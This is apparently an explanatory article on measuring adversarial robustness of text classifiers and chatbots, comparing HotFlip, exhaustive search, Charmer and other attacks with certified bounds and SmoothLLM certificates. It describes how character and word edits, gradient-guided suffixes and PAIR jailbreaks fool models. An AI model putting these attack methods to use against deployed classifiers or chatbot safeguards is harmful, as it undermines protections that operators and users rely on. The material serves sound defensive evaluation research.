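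Comparing attacks shows which is stronger, but not how far the strongest is from the worst case. For short texts with few permitted changes, trying every combination can find the worst case. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this for small convolutional classifiers in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. A typo could replace each letter with only one particular neighbour on the keyboard, so the 26-letter review "you've seen them a million times" has 26 single typos and 2,951 combinations of up to three. The longest review had about 1.4 million combinations.

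They compared this exhaustive search with HotFlip, which uses the gradient to score single swaps. They allowed up to three typos or three synonym swaps in a film review and up to two typos in a news article. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Training | Unaltered | After HotFlip | After exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | On HotFlip examples | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
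| | With bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | On HotFlip examples | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| | With bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| News, typos | Ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| | On HotFlip examples | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| | With bounds | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For typos in film reviews, HotFlip overstated the robustness of the classifier trained on HotFlip's own examples by 49 points. It also ranked that classifier slightly ahead of the one trained with bounds (explained in the next part), which was actually 47 points better. For synonyms, HotFlip was never off by more than about two points. There were far fewer synonym combinations to miss, at most 5,136 per review.

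These gaps don't measure interactions. Huang and colleagues show four adversarial examples that HotFlip missed, and each contains just one change. In one, changing "seen" to "sern" switched a review's classification from negative to positive. Querying the model on each typo separately would have found this example, so at least some of the gap came from poor gradient estimates.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) makes the same comparison for other kinds of edit. When an attacker could insert one letter and replace another, a film-review classifier trained on HotFlip examples had 70.4% accuracy against HotFlip and 33.4% against exhaustive search. For news classifiers trained the same way, the two accuracies differed by at most 3.3 percentage points when edits were limited to the first 30 or 35 characters.

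### Bounds that cover every combination

Interval bound propagation gives a guarantee without trying each combination. Although the effects of changes on a model's score may not add up, the changes to its input do. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that represents the original text, $p_i$ the list after change $i$ alone, and $x_S$ the list after all the changes in $S$. If each change affects a different position, then

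$$x_S - x = \sum_{i \in S} (p_i - x)$$

With at most $\delta$ changes, every altered text therefore lies inside a shape whose corners are $x$ and the points $x + \delta(p_i - x)$. The shape has only one corner per single change, plus the original, however many combinations it contains. The method computes the lowest and highest values of each first-layer unit at these corners, then uses those limits to compute limits for the next layer, and so on. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, no permitted combination can fool the model.

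The limits can be much too wide. Suppose two units both equal $z$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two units as if they could vary separately. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the guarantee holds, is therefore a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy after an attack}$$

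*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports both bounds for 1,000 long film reviews, using a genetic algorithm as the attack. A convolutional classifier trained on randomly altered reviews had 35.2% accuracy after the attack and 0.3% certified accuracy, so its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between those figures. A classifier trained to keep the limits narrow had 75.0% and 74.2%, so its worst-case accuracy is known to within one percentage point. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

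It also nearly eliminated the errors that took many word changes to produce. The genetic attack either fooled this classifier with a couple of words or didn't fool it at all. A failed search over one or two changes is therefore better evidence that larger combinations would also fail for a model like this than for an ordinary one.

The limits get looser as networks get deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they are too loose to use on BERT. The paper's method certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews and 76.45% of IMDB film reviews against word substitutions.

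### Larger models

Exhaustive search is infeasible when an attacker can insert, delete or replace any character, so studies of larger models usually compare attacks with each other. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduces Charmer, which tests each position with a single edit, tries every character at the 20 most sensitive positions, makes the best edit, and then scores the positions again. On a BERT news classifier, Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of texts with an average of 3.7 edits. DeepWordBug, an older attack that ranks words once, succeeded on 60.5% with an average of 11.8 edits. The same classifier keeps 39.5% of its correct predictions under DeepWordBug but only 1.5% under Charmer. The two attacks allow different edits, so rescoring may not explain the whole difference.

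The choice of attack can even reverse a conclusion. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), a BERT classifier kept 58.2% accuracy under A2T, a word-substitution attack designed to use little compute, and 26.0% under TextFooler. Training BERT on a second dataset beforehand lowered its accuracy under A2T to 54.2% but raised its accuracy under TextFooler to 29.0%. These results alone don't show whether the extra training made the model more robust.

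For chatbots, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives a weaker, probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. The certificate relies on a curve of how an attack's success falls as more characters change. The curve fitted well in tests on two 2023 models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, but its shape depended on the model and the attack. Success fell faster for nonsensical suffixes from a gradient-guided search than for PAIR, in which a language model writes the prompts. A certificate based on one attack's curve therefore may not hold for another, and an evaluator can't fit a curve to an attack that nobody has found yet.

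### Training on examples from a ranking

Adversarial training needs new altered inputs throughout training, so the attack has to be fast. The genetic attack took over three hours on 1,000 film reviews. At that rate, a single pass through 20,000 training reviews would take more than 60 hours. HotFlip's gradient estimates are fast enough to use in training.

Some of the resulting robustness is real. The gains below come from Huang and colleagues' figures, in percentage points over ordinary training:

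| Task | Gain measured by HotFlip | Gain measured by exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | 38.4 | 15.5 |
| Film reviews, synonyms | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| News, typos | 10.1 | 16.5 |

In the first task, HotFlip made the gain from training look more than twice its actual size, but in the third it understated the gain. Exhaustive search still made the classifier fail on about three-quarters of reviews in the first task, so the training was far from a complete defence.

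A stronger search during training can make a classifier more robust. The 2020 paper on string transformations also trained classifiers with a mixture of bounds and altered examples found by either HotFlip or an explicit search. In the test with one insertion and one replacement, accuracy after exhaustive search was 33.4% with HotFlip training alone, 44.7% with bounds and HotFlip, and 55.2% with bounds and explicit search. When tested with HotFlip instead, the three ranked in the opposite order, at 70.4%, 66.3% and 65.0%.

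Gradient attacks have this problem too. Zhong and Liu tested a network trained on Croce and Hein's joint gradient attack. It kept 61.1% accuracy under that attack but only 4.5% under Zhong and Liu's combination. A network trained on Zhong and Liu's own gradient attack kept 61.7% under the combination, but its accuracy under the gradient attack alone would have been at least 81.7%. Testing a model only with the attack used in its training is therefore likely to overstate its robustness.

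Training against even a single gradient attack can be slow if the attack takes many steps. One-step attacks are faster but may cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the weak attack. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies fast training against changes to a few pixels and, as its title indicates, concludes that the loss must be smoothed.

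### What an evaluation should report

Suppose an evaluator runs a fixed-order search on 1,000 texts and the model still classifies 620 correctly. A robust accuracy of 62% means little without the following details:

- **The permitted changes.** The evaluator should define them on the original text. The 2019 paper on word substitutions points out that if each change affects which others are allowed, it is hard to say what the attacker can do. There is then no clear set of texts to search exhaustively or to bound.
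- **The search and its budget.** This includes how the search scored single changes, whether it scored them again, and how many queries it could use per text. If accuracy was still falling when the queries ran out, a larger budget would probably lower it further.
- **A joint search on a sample.** Only the 620 survivors need more testing. If a beam search or a search over pairs breaks 23 of 100 randomly chosen survivors, the estimated robust accuracy falls from 62% to about 48%, with a margin of error of about five points either way.
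- **An additivity check.** Besides comparing joint effects with single effects, the evaluator can count the texts on which almost every single effect was close to zero. The ranking had little to work with on those texts, so their survival is weak evidence of robustness.

Successful attacks need checking too. If some of the altered texts counted as successes no longer fit their original labels, the accuracy after the attack may fall below the worst-case accuracy and no longer be an upper bound on it.

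*DecisionRobust* (2026) is a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images. Across 1,332 text samples, the attacks changed a correct answer from a model called Jev in 69.7% of cases, but in only 36.6% when the altered text also had to pass label checks. The benchmark reruns the unaltered texts as a baseline, because a model's answers can vary without any attack. The texts altered to fool Jev fooled five other models less often. However, nobody searched for changes that would fool those five models in particular, so their lower failure rates don't show that they are more robust than Jev.
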